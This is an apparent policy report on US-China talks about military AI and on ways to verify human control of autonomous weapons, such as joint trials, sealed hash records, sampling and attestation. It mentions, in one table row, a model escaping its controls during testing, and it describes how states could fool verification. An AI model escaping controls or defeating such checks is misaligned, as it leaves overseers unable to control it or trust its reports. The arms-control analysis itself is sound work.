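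A proposal that the governments had less reason to adopt on their own would be a better test of the experts' influence. By spring 2024 the experts had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons in general should operate under appropriate human oversight, but the presidents endorsed only the nuclear principle. That principle still leaves considerable room for AI in nuclear systems. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has found signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic.

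### Experts without authority

Sceptics object that experts can't commit their governments to anything. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team who once worked in government, accepts this but sees an advantage in it. In the Brookings podcast from July 2026, he argues that governments can let experts explore an idea and deny any connection with it if it goes badly. Officials also lack the time for "100-hour dialogues" or for writing long studies of every problem. Edelman says Track II may produce better ideas than official talks, though he does not claim that it has better access.

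This is a reasonable defence of the dialogue as a source of proposals, but it also limits how much credit the dialogue deserves, because a government that can adopt an idea and deny where it came from leaves little evidence of influence. Neither government had publicly endorsed the September 2026 proposals when AsiaOne reported on them.

A second objection is that the Chinese participants are not independent of the state. Two members of the working group that wrote the Chinese glossary came from the military's National University of Defense Technology. CISS (2026) reports that the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese military's main research institute, also took part in its July 2026 seminar on military AI. An American who wants an unofficial Chinese opinion may therefore hear a carefully prepared version of the government's view.

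Close government ties also make some participants worth meeting. Velikhov could help American scientists in the 1980s because he had access to Gorbachev, and a Chinese scholar with no official contacts could do little with an American proposal. Kahl was not a typical private citizen either, but an American former official can criticise the government in public at much less risk than a Chinese participant can.

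The Chinese experts disagree with one another on some subjects. In January 2025 Lu said he doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. Xiao replied that other Chinese scientists strongly believed it would come. Sun's criticism of human control that exists only on paper is better evidence of independence, because it concerns how armed forces use weapons. But on autonomous weapons, the Chinese glossary mostly repeats what the government told the United Nations in 2022.

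The American glossary also borrows from official documents, but the Pentagon has published many more. Schneider noted in January 2025 that the American side was still waiting for comparable public statements from China. The Chinese experts could read much of American policy before they arrived, so the Americans probably had more to learn from the meetings.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University sees a related problem in official communication. She thinks Chinese officials do not want to talk to Americans in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. This is a serious objection to Jiang's hotline, but it matters less for Track II, because experts meet long before a crisis and could help leaders decide in advance what a duty officer may say.

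The expert talks could also continue merely out of habit. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that official talks without clear goals might turn into a ritual. The risk is at least as great for experts, who do not have to produce an agreement. After seven years, the teams were still asking for a shared definition of human control.

Ryan Hass of Brookings replies that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing while others moved the work forward sharply. Schneider introduced the scenarios partly to stop participants from reciting prepared positions. These answers are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them without records of the meetings.

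Lu wants discussions of AI to pay more attention to technical safety, where he thinks the two sides can agree more easily. He draws this lesson from earlier talks on cyberspace, in which governments spent years discussing responsible behaviour, then accused each other of breaking norms that no one could verify. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published definitions and proposals but, unlike the American and Soviet scientists of the 1980s, no joint measurements.

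## What happened when the two governments took up the subject?

Unlike the experts at Brookings and Tsinghua, American and Chinese officials can make commitments for their governments. They met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, then held no further formal talks on its risks for two years. During that time, Biden and Xi agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026 and agreed to create a dialogue and an incident channel, but the two governments have often given different accounts of what was agreed.

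### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, so officials had six months to prepare for the meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame its poor result on a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, to a meeting about military uses of AI. China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade.

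The two governments also wanted different things. American officials said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. A technical team could have explained how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it had no power to lift controls on chip exports. The Chinese diplomats may not have been the right people to judge such a test.

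The evidence that the governments' meeting was badly prepared is weaker. DefenseScoop (2024), a defence technology news site, describes an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts in Thailand that week as well planned and "deeper-diving". But it had spoken to people involved in the Thailand meeting, who had reason to think well of it. The makeup of the official delegations is better evidence, since after six months the two governments had apparently still not agreed on what kind of people should attend.

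No second round of talks followed. In July 2024 China broke off separate talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, as Davenport recounts in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Four months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan quotes these words from the American account of the meeting. The two presidents also called in more general terms for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI.

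The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments negotiated only when and how to announce it, because each already had its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. If so, the statement changed neither country's policy. It still showed each government that the other was willing to commit itself publicly, at a time when their official nuclear talks had stopped.

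The statement covers only the last step before a launch. Stanislav Petrov, who judged the Soviet missile alarm of 1983 to be false, was deciding whether to pass on a warning, not whether to use nuclear weapons. A government could replace an officer like him with software, have another program recommend targets and give its president five minutes to approve a strike. It would still be keeping to the statement, because a person would have made the decision to use the weapons.

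Biden and Xi did not define human control or give either side a way to check the other's nuclear forces. They also did not address AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. For conventional weapons, they offered only the call for prudence, which would not stop a navy from letting the patrol boat at the reef choose its own targets.

### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official talks to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It decided not to release the model publicly. Criminals with a similar model could attack either country, so the two governments shared a danger, although it had little to do with warships.

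Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" of good practice to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no details of its scope, according to aisafetychina. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington had hinted at something broader, urging the two countries to "check brakes before setting off".

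Bessent said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). This may have reassured Americans who feared making concessions, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to wonder whether the United States would keep talking if China caught up.

The two sides' accounts differed on nuclear weapons as well. Trump said he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit, Davenport reports.

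Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable that China did not confirm. On 14 July, just after the eight weeks had passed, MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing whom each government should send to the first meeting. They repeated a rumour that China might choose Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's highest leadership body. Cai would bring authority, but they warned that the mismatch at Geneva could recur unless each side sent both senior officials and technical experts.

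### Washington, September 2026

AI came up when Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for trade talks in New York on 20 September. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the economic talks and mentions AI only in its last sentence.

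Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Xi told Trump that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He wanted to exchange views on AI's benefits as well as its risks. Both governments then published lists of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two versions of the AI agreement, which are similar but not identical.

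| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI). The Chinese list doesn't use the term. The difference is probably harmless, because the administration uses SI to mean all AI, but it shows that the two governments could not agree on a name for their dialogue. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they count the New York meeting as an earlier one.

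Each government stressed a different side of the agreement. Before the summit, Bessent said he wanted to move from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Afterwards, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

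### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November and hugged briefly, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

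The day after the meeting, Bessent gave an interview to CNBC, in which he called an agreement on military AI one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
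- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. Suppose an officer sends out an armed patrol boat, and an hour later it selects a warship and rams it without anyone's approval. This would break the agreement under Bessent's first description, because no person took part in the decision to attack. Under the second, the answer would depend on whether attacking one ship is a major military action. The third might allow the attack even if it counted as a major operation, since an officer had launched the boat.

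In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them.

China's government could easily have accepted the principle Bessent described. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, and criticised "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026) reports that Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of AI from American companies.

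This makes the gap in the Chinese account more puzzling, because China could have used an American promise of restraint in later criticism. Perhaps Xi endorsed human control in general and Bessent made the endorsement sound more specific. Or Xi may have agreed in private but not wanted to limit Chinese forces in public. Until the governments publish a shared text, the safest conclusion is that both presidents support human control in principle. The 2024 nuclear statement was firmer, because the White House published its wording.

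It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, and their governments could count that as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials or experts.

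On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), so it was apparently not yet working. Neither of the two reports on Shenzhen mentions it, and no public evidence shows that anyone has used it.

### Who would answer?

Economic officials seem likely to have a large part in running the channel, since Bessent led the American side in New York and He led the Chinese side. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on creating the channel there. Neither government has said who will staff it or announced a role for its armed forces. The two militaries have been negotiating their crisis memorandum separately.

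This division would matter if the patrol boat suddenly turned towards the destroyer. A Chinese naval officer who learned of a fault might have to tell the defence ministry, which would tell He's staff, who would contact the US Treasury. The Treasury would then call the Pentagon, which would call the ship. If each of these five steps took only ten minutes, the warning would arrive after 50 minutes, but the captain has only two minutes. The channel could still help the two governments explain what had happened after a collision, before either retaliated.

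Economic officials do have some advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and already meet often. A cyberattack on banks or the theft of a model is also closer to their work than a fault in a boat. They could handle such attacks and thefts themselves and pass military problems to a naval duty officer, if their governments gave them one to call.

But their involvement also ties the dialogue to trade. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considers the building of new institutions one of the May summit's most important results, though few people noticed it. The same summit was part of a truce over tariffs, chips and rare minerals. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the leaders extended the truce by only two months in September. They left its future for another meeting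 in Miami in mid-December. If the truce fails, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

U.S. arms sales to Taiwan could also end the dialogue. In May 2026 Trump was holding back an arms package for the island worth at least $12 billion, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". China gave such sales as its reason for stopping the nuclear talks in 2024, and it could stop the AI talks for the same reason if Trump approved the package.

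So far, the dialogue has depended on the two presidents, who had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an attempt to extend stability beyond personal diplomacy. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on experience with the 1998 maritime agreement. They argue that such channels can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in them. The SI Dialogue arguably meets the last condition, but its scope is all of AI, and the governments announced a date for only one exchange. Even regular meetings and a narrow scope do not guarantee that a channel will last, since China suspended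 the maritime talks in 2022.

### What would they report?

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents belong in the channel. The Americans first proposed it for incidents that affect national security, and Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents", but the published texts refer only to SI or AI incidents. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so Chinese officials might also want warnings about political material that Americans would regard as free speech.

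Even when both sides would benefit from a warning, the one that knows about the problem may have reasons to keep quiet.

| Possible incident | Why a government might report it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal a powerful model | They could attack either country | The theft would expose weak security at a leading company |
| A model escapes its controls during a company's test | The other country's companies could look for the same fault | The company may not have told its own government |
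| A defensive AI system attacks a foreign network by mistake | The victim might think the attack was deliberate | The owner would reveal what its cyber defences can do |
| A sensor fault turns a patrol boat towards a warship | The warship might open fire | The owner would reveal a weakness, and may consider the matter a naval one |

The published texts do not require either government to report any of these. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, which would allow warnings but not require them. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971, when they committed to notifying each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

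The published texts also set no penalty for failing to report a malfunction, and outsiders would often be unable to prove that a government had withheld a report. A crew harassed at sea knows who did it and can complain, but the victim of a malfunctioning AI system may see only that its network has failed or that a boat has changed course. If no report arrives, the other government may have nothing to report, may not know about the fault, or may be hiding it.

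A duty to answer questions might work better than a duty to report. For example, the American government could ask whether a Chinese boat was under control, and China would have to reply within an agreed time. The answer might be false, but the Americans would at least know whether China had replied.

### A technical exchange or military promises?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to explain how they test AI models and reduce particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, AI help with making biological weapons, and errors that damage critical infrastructure. Each side could adopt the other's methods or ignore them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this a "parallel" approach, because neither country's safety measures would depend on what the other does.

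On this view, export controls, access to American models and China's policy of releasing its models openly would stay off the agenda. The main argument for leaving them out is what happened in Geneva. Once officials start bargaining over chips, engineers' safety advice becomes part of the bargaining, and a trade dispute can stop the advice altogether. A purely technical exchange could, at least in principle, continue through such a dispute.

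It would do less to help the captain at the reef. MacCarthy and Schonander's first list of dangers does not include encounters between armed forces, and they say the parties should not aim even for shared norms. Government experts could spend years comparing tests of language models without learning how either navy's boats behave when they lose their radio link. Including military test engineers would help, although armed forces have more to hide than civilian agencies do.

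Others want the governments to agree on limits. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with "red lines", including one on autonomous military escalation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest" ones on American capabilities. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed controls.

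Part of the argument for military commitments is that technical experts need years to build trust, and navies are already deploying crewless boats. Naval officers need to know sooner what the other side's boats are allowed to do. They would know part of this from a rule like Kahl's, under which a person must authorise any shot in a routine encounter.

Beijing would be reluctant to accept McGuire's version. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports sharing incident reports and testing methods, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone. An agreement that constrained China more than the United States would probably meet the same objection. Triolo's red lines could apply equally to both countries, so China is more likely to accept them.

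A technical exchange is easier to start because neither side has to give anything up, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of either side's intentions. A promise to keep people in charge of weapons would be better evidence if a government that broke it risked being found out. That risk is now small because nothing the two governments have agreed since 2024 provides for verification.

A promise that nobody can check could even make the incident channel less useful. Suppose the two countries adopted the strictest version of what Bessent described, and a Chinese boat then fired on an American ship because of a software fault. China could report that a machine had attacked without human involvement, which would look like a breach of the agreement, or claim that an officer had approved the shot, which would be admitting to a deliberate attack. Officials might well say nothing. The governments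 could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt and honest report of a malfunction would not count as a breach, but they would then need a way to tell a real malfunction from an excuse.

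## How could one state show another that its autonomous systems comply?

If a Chinese patrol boat fired on an American ship and Beijing blamed a software fault, Washington would want evidence. A physical inspection of the boat would provide little, since its autonomy lies in its software. Armed forces would refuse to let a rival read code that exposes the boat's weaknesses, and even if they allowed it, the owner could upload another version as soon as the inspectors left. In *Verification Is Possible*, the German physicist and disarmament researcher Altmann (2024) therefore calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack autonomously.

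A ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be easier to check, since inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann thinks they won't give them up. Inspectors also can't measure autonomy the way scientists once measured nuclear explosions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that researchers can't yet examine the inside of an AI model and draw conclusions that all experts would accept.

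A state can still try to prove something narrower. It might want to show any of these:

- Its system passed a safety test.
- A person authorised a particular attack.
- The software now at sea is the version that passed the test.

A state would have to prove separately that an autonomous boat passed its tests, that it runs the tested software, and that an operator approves its attacks. A boat that passed every test could still attack without orders, and an operator could approve an attack by a boat running untested software.

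### Watching a trial

A state's simplest option is to let the other side watch. Altmann recommends observing manoeuvres and inspecting bases, as European states agreed to do for tanks and other conventional weapons. American officers at a trial of a Chinese patrol boat would see only how it behaved that day, such as how fast it turned and how it reacted to other craft. They could also see much of this at sea.

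A few successful trials provide little evidence about rare faults. If the chance of a sudden turn on each close pass is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the earlier example, faults caused 100 sudden turns in every 10,000 passes, while a safer boat had one. About 300 passes without a sudden turn would show, with 95% confidence, that a boat's rate was below 1 in 100. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes, or more than four years at 20 passes a day. Visitors could therefore catch a careless design, but to confirm a very safe one they would have to rely on the owner's simulations and records.

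The calculation also assumes that the boat meets the same conditions in service as in the trial. AI systems often perform much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. It might do badly in the tropics or East Asia. Engineers who keep adjusting such a system to do well in its tests can make it worse everywhere else. Even an honest owner might therefore show visitors a boat that is safe in the trial but later fails near the reef.

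A dishonest owner could program the boat to recognise the test range from its coordinates and behave well only there. The owner could also have a hidden operator steer the boat by radio during the trial.

### Designing the test together

Both tricks become harder if the visitors help to design the test. Each side could write scenarios, such as a lost radio link, a failed sensor or a fishing boat crossing ahead, and a random draw could decide which ones to run. The owner could still prepare for every scenario on the list, but if the list were long, it would have little choice except to build a boat that copes with most of them.

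Neither side should control the draw. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, suggest using public random numbers. Sources include the EuroMillions lottery and a University of Chile service that uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.

The visitors also need to trust the instruments. In nuclear inspections, the host has a strong incentive to tamper with the equipment that measures its warheads. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes a trend towards simple equipment that both sides design together, but calls the problem of tampering unsolved. Instruments are easier to trust in a boat trial because each navy can bring its own radar and cameras, as American and Soviet physicists each brought detectors to the *Slava*.

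A joint test reveals more than a trial the owner plans alone, because the visitors choose the hard cases. But both navies would probably leave out jamming to avoid exposing weaknesses and techniques that matter in war, so the test would miss one of the most likely causes of trouble near a destroyer.

Agreeing on the test beforehand makes the result harder to dismiss. Patton and Podvig warn that a state can decline an invitation to a rival's display or challenge what it is shown. In January 2019, Russia presented its 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés to answer the American charge that the missile violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States was not persuaded and left the treaty that August.

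### Sealed records of attacks

Trials can't show who ordered an attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed checking this after the attack. They were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want to ban autonomous weapons. Their scheme would require a state to prove that a person ordered each attack its boat actually made, but not that the boat is unable to attack alone.

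1. When an operator chooses a target and orders an attack, the control console stores the images and data on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A recorder at the console calculates a cryptographic hash of all this, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because everyone would know its design.
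3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also detects when the weapon fires and records the time, with a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation may ask for the record of a particular attack. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the one it holds.

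The two hashes will differ if anyone has changed even one bit of the record. The order's timestamp at the console must also be earlier than the shot's timestamp at the weapon, since a later order can't have caused the shot.

Modern hash functions turn a file of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, explain that no one can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or find two files with the same string. With 256 bits, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. But a rival could guess the contents of a very short file. If the file held only "authorised" or "unauthorised", the rival could hash both words and see which result matched. The owner therefore adds a secret random number to each file before hashing it, and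 reveals the number only when it discloses the file.

Hash functions can also become insecure over time. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and his co-authors suggest that the two sides each choose a function they trust and combine them, so that the result is secure as long as either function is.

Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the collected hashes would get only "strings of gibberish", but the time stamps would also show how often and when a state's uncrewed weapons fired. An opened record would reveal far more, including what the operator could see. Altmann therefore allows a delay of months before a record is opened, though probably not much more than a year. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

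### How many records to open

Nobody would want to open every record, so a rival can check a random sample. Suppose a state publishes the hashes of 2,000 engagement records and later alters 100 of the records, or 5%, to hide that machines chose the targets. Its rival then picks 60 records at random to open. Each has a 95% chance of being unaltered, so the chance that all 60 are unaltered is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The rival therefore has about a 95% chance of opening at least one altered record, whose hash will not match the published one.

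If a fraction *f* of a large set of records has been altered and the rival opens *n* of them, the chance of exposing at least one altered record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of records altered | Chance of exposure with 60 opened | Records to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Random checks can therefore expose repeated cheating but would probably miss a single forbidden attack. The victim of such an attack would do better to ask for the record of that event. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggests investigating suspicious attacks and possibly also making a quota of random checks.

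The state must publish all the hashes before anyone draws the sample, or it could alter only the records that no one had picked. It also can't be free to refuse to open a record, even on grounds of secrecy, because it would then keep any altered ones closed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

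### Records that were false from the start

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true. Suppose a boat chooses a target by itself, and the console combines the real images with an old video of an operator pressing a button. If the glass box then seals the result, every later check will succeed, because the owner never needs to alter the sealed file.

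Sampling also fails if the state leaves attacks out of its records. Suppose people authorise 1,900 of its 2,000 attacks, machines decide on the other 100, and the state records only the 1,900. As before, 5% of the attacks break the rule, but the rival can open all 1,900 records and find nothing wrong, because the other 100 attacks have no hashes to draw.

The glass box on the weapon makes both kinds of fraud harder. It would log a shot that no console had ordered, so the state would have to disable the box, feed it false data or use an unregistered weapon. A forger would also need to have the false order ready before the shot, or the records would show that the order came afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann want inspectors to check the boxes regularly, but they admit that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult.

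A genuine record may also show very little human control, because even a hasty approval produces a valid hash. Gubrud and Altmann's stricter standard requires commanders to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they can't. The video would at least show how long the operator looked before pressing the button, but the American and Chinese glossaries differ on whether that was long enough.

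Some evidence does not depend on the owner's records at all. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, lists several clues:

- A weapon that responds faster than a person could may be acting alone.
- Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events are unlikely to have an operator each, although drones following a programmed route can look similar.
- Wreckage with no means of receiving remote commands is strong evidence of autonomy, while wreckage without a specialised AI chip points the other way.
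- Intelligence agencies may intercept orders to use autonomous weapons.

Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. But the crew of a destroyer would know when and where a boat had attacked them, so it would be suspicious if the boat's owner had no record for that minute. A state could more easily hide an attack on people who didn't know whose weapon had hit them or had nowhere to complain.

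Patton and Podvig's plan for missile silos shows how independent observation makes hashes more useful. A state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos and publishes hashes of a secret list of 200 empty ones. Every six months, a random number selects an entry, and the state opens that silo for commercial satellites to photograph. A state that secretly kept 150 missiles would have to list 50 loaded silos as empty, so each draw would have a one in four chance of exposing it. Inspectors could not check the record of an attack by observing the attack itself, because it would be over long before anyone opened the record.

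Sealed records might be more useful for accidents than for attacks. Altmann thinks they could serve as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, if both sides trust an intermediary to hold the hashes. The patrol boat's owner could seal the boat's steering and sensor logs every ten seconds and immediately send the hashes to the intermediary. After a collision, it could open the logs for those two minutes and show that a sensor had failed. It could not invent a fault afterwards, because the intermediary would already hold the hashes of the real logs, but a government that had planned the collision as an attack could still have prepared false logs beforehand.

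### Checking the software at sea

A boat's owner could use remote attestation to show that the boat still runs the software that passed the test. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes this as an exchange of cryptographic messages through which a trusted verifier checks the software on a distant device. In a typical version, both navies record the hash of the software at the trial. Later, the verifier sends the boat a new random number. A secure chip on board hashes the software now running, signs the hash together with the random number, and sends back the signed result. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

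The exchange reveals almost nothing about how the software works, but it shows when the owner changes it. If the chip also checks charts, correcting one buoy alters the hash as thoroughly as installing a new targeting program. The owner would have to repeat the test after every update or ask its rival to accept a new hash without an explanation. If the navies left charts and settings out of the check to avoid this, the owner could hide a change in them.

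Engineers developed attestation mainly to protect an owner from hackers. When a state uses it to check a rival's boat, the rival is the owner and has sole access to the boat. The rival could install a second computer that takes over the steering, or extract the chip's secret key and use it to sign false answers. The approved software might also contain an autonomous attack mode that an officer could switch on without changing the program.

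Aarne and Petrie examine a more ambitious version in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A tamper-resistant processor would sit beside an AI chip and either report how the chip is used or block forbidden uses. A state might use such a processor to prove that its drones need a person's approval to attack. Aarne and Petrie call the military application "quite speculative". No one knows how to turn such a commitment into a rule that a processor can check, or how to stop the owner from swapping the chip when a war begins. Other states would also need to confirm that the processor controlled the drone without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

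They also discuss who could build a processor that both sides trust. The two governments might design one together and make each other justify every choice, because a hidden weakness can be very hard to find in a finished design. Or each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would then test samples from the factory. If they tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, by the same formula as for the engagement records.

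A device that only reports could stop reporting at any moment. If the reports stopped in peacetime, a destroyer captain would at least know to keep well clear of the boat. In a war, neither side would expect the reports to continue.

### What research on AI agreements adds

Most current research on verifying AI agreements is about data centres. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as the chips' electricity use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

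Little of the equipment would help show that a patrol boat complies, because the boat needs only a few chips and the rule concerns who orders an attack, not how much computing someone has done. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

The methods that rely on people are easier to transfer and need little new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A few trusted programmers could add a hidden attack mode to a boat and might keep it secret. But Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials in autonomous mode, which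 a state would struggle to conceal. If they are right, intelligence agencies are more likely to discover a fleet that has practised attacking on its own than a hidden attack mode that no one has yet used.

Baker and colleagues also separate checks on what a state declares from searches for what it leaves out. Sealed records need both, because a record may be false and an attack may go unlogged. Zero-knowledge proofs, which allow a state to prove a statement about secret data without showing the data, could help with declarations. Perry and Zhukov (2025) apply them to nuclear arms control in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. A navy might use such a proof to show that every sealed record contains a valid operator's code, and so open fewer videos. But the proof would not show that the records are true.

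Research on how rivals would check each other is less advanced. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. By its own account, it also does not investigate active concealment enough. Two navies would need answers on both points before they relied on any of the methods it surveys.

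### What scientists could try now

Altmann thinks computer scientists could already build and test glass boxes in simulations. He also wants them to study cheating systematically and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack. Tests on military equipment would have to wait until governments cooperate. One of his models is the Trilateral Initiative, in which American, Russian and international experts worked on ways to check surplus nuclear material.

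| Method | What American and Chinese scientists could try together | What would need serving officers and classified access |
|---|---|---|
| Observed and joint trials | Write scenarios and run them on a civilian boat | Trials with weapons, jamming or warships nearby |
| Sealed records | Build glass boxes for a simulated attack and try to forge the records | Fitting the boxes to real weapons and deciding when to open a record |
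| Random sampling | Hold a mock inspection with invented records | Opening records of real attacks |
| Software attestation | Check a publicly available autopilot, with chips from both countries | Identifying the software in service and every computer that can steer the boat |

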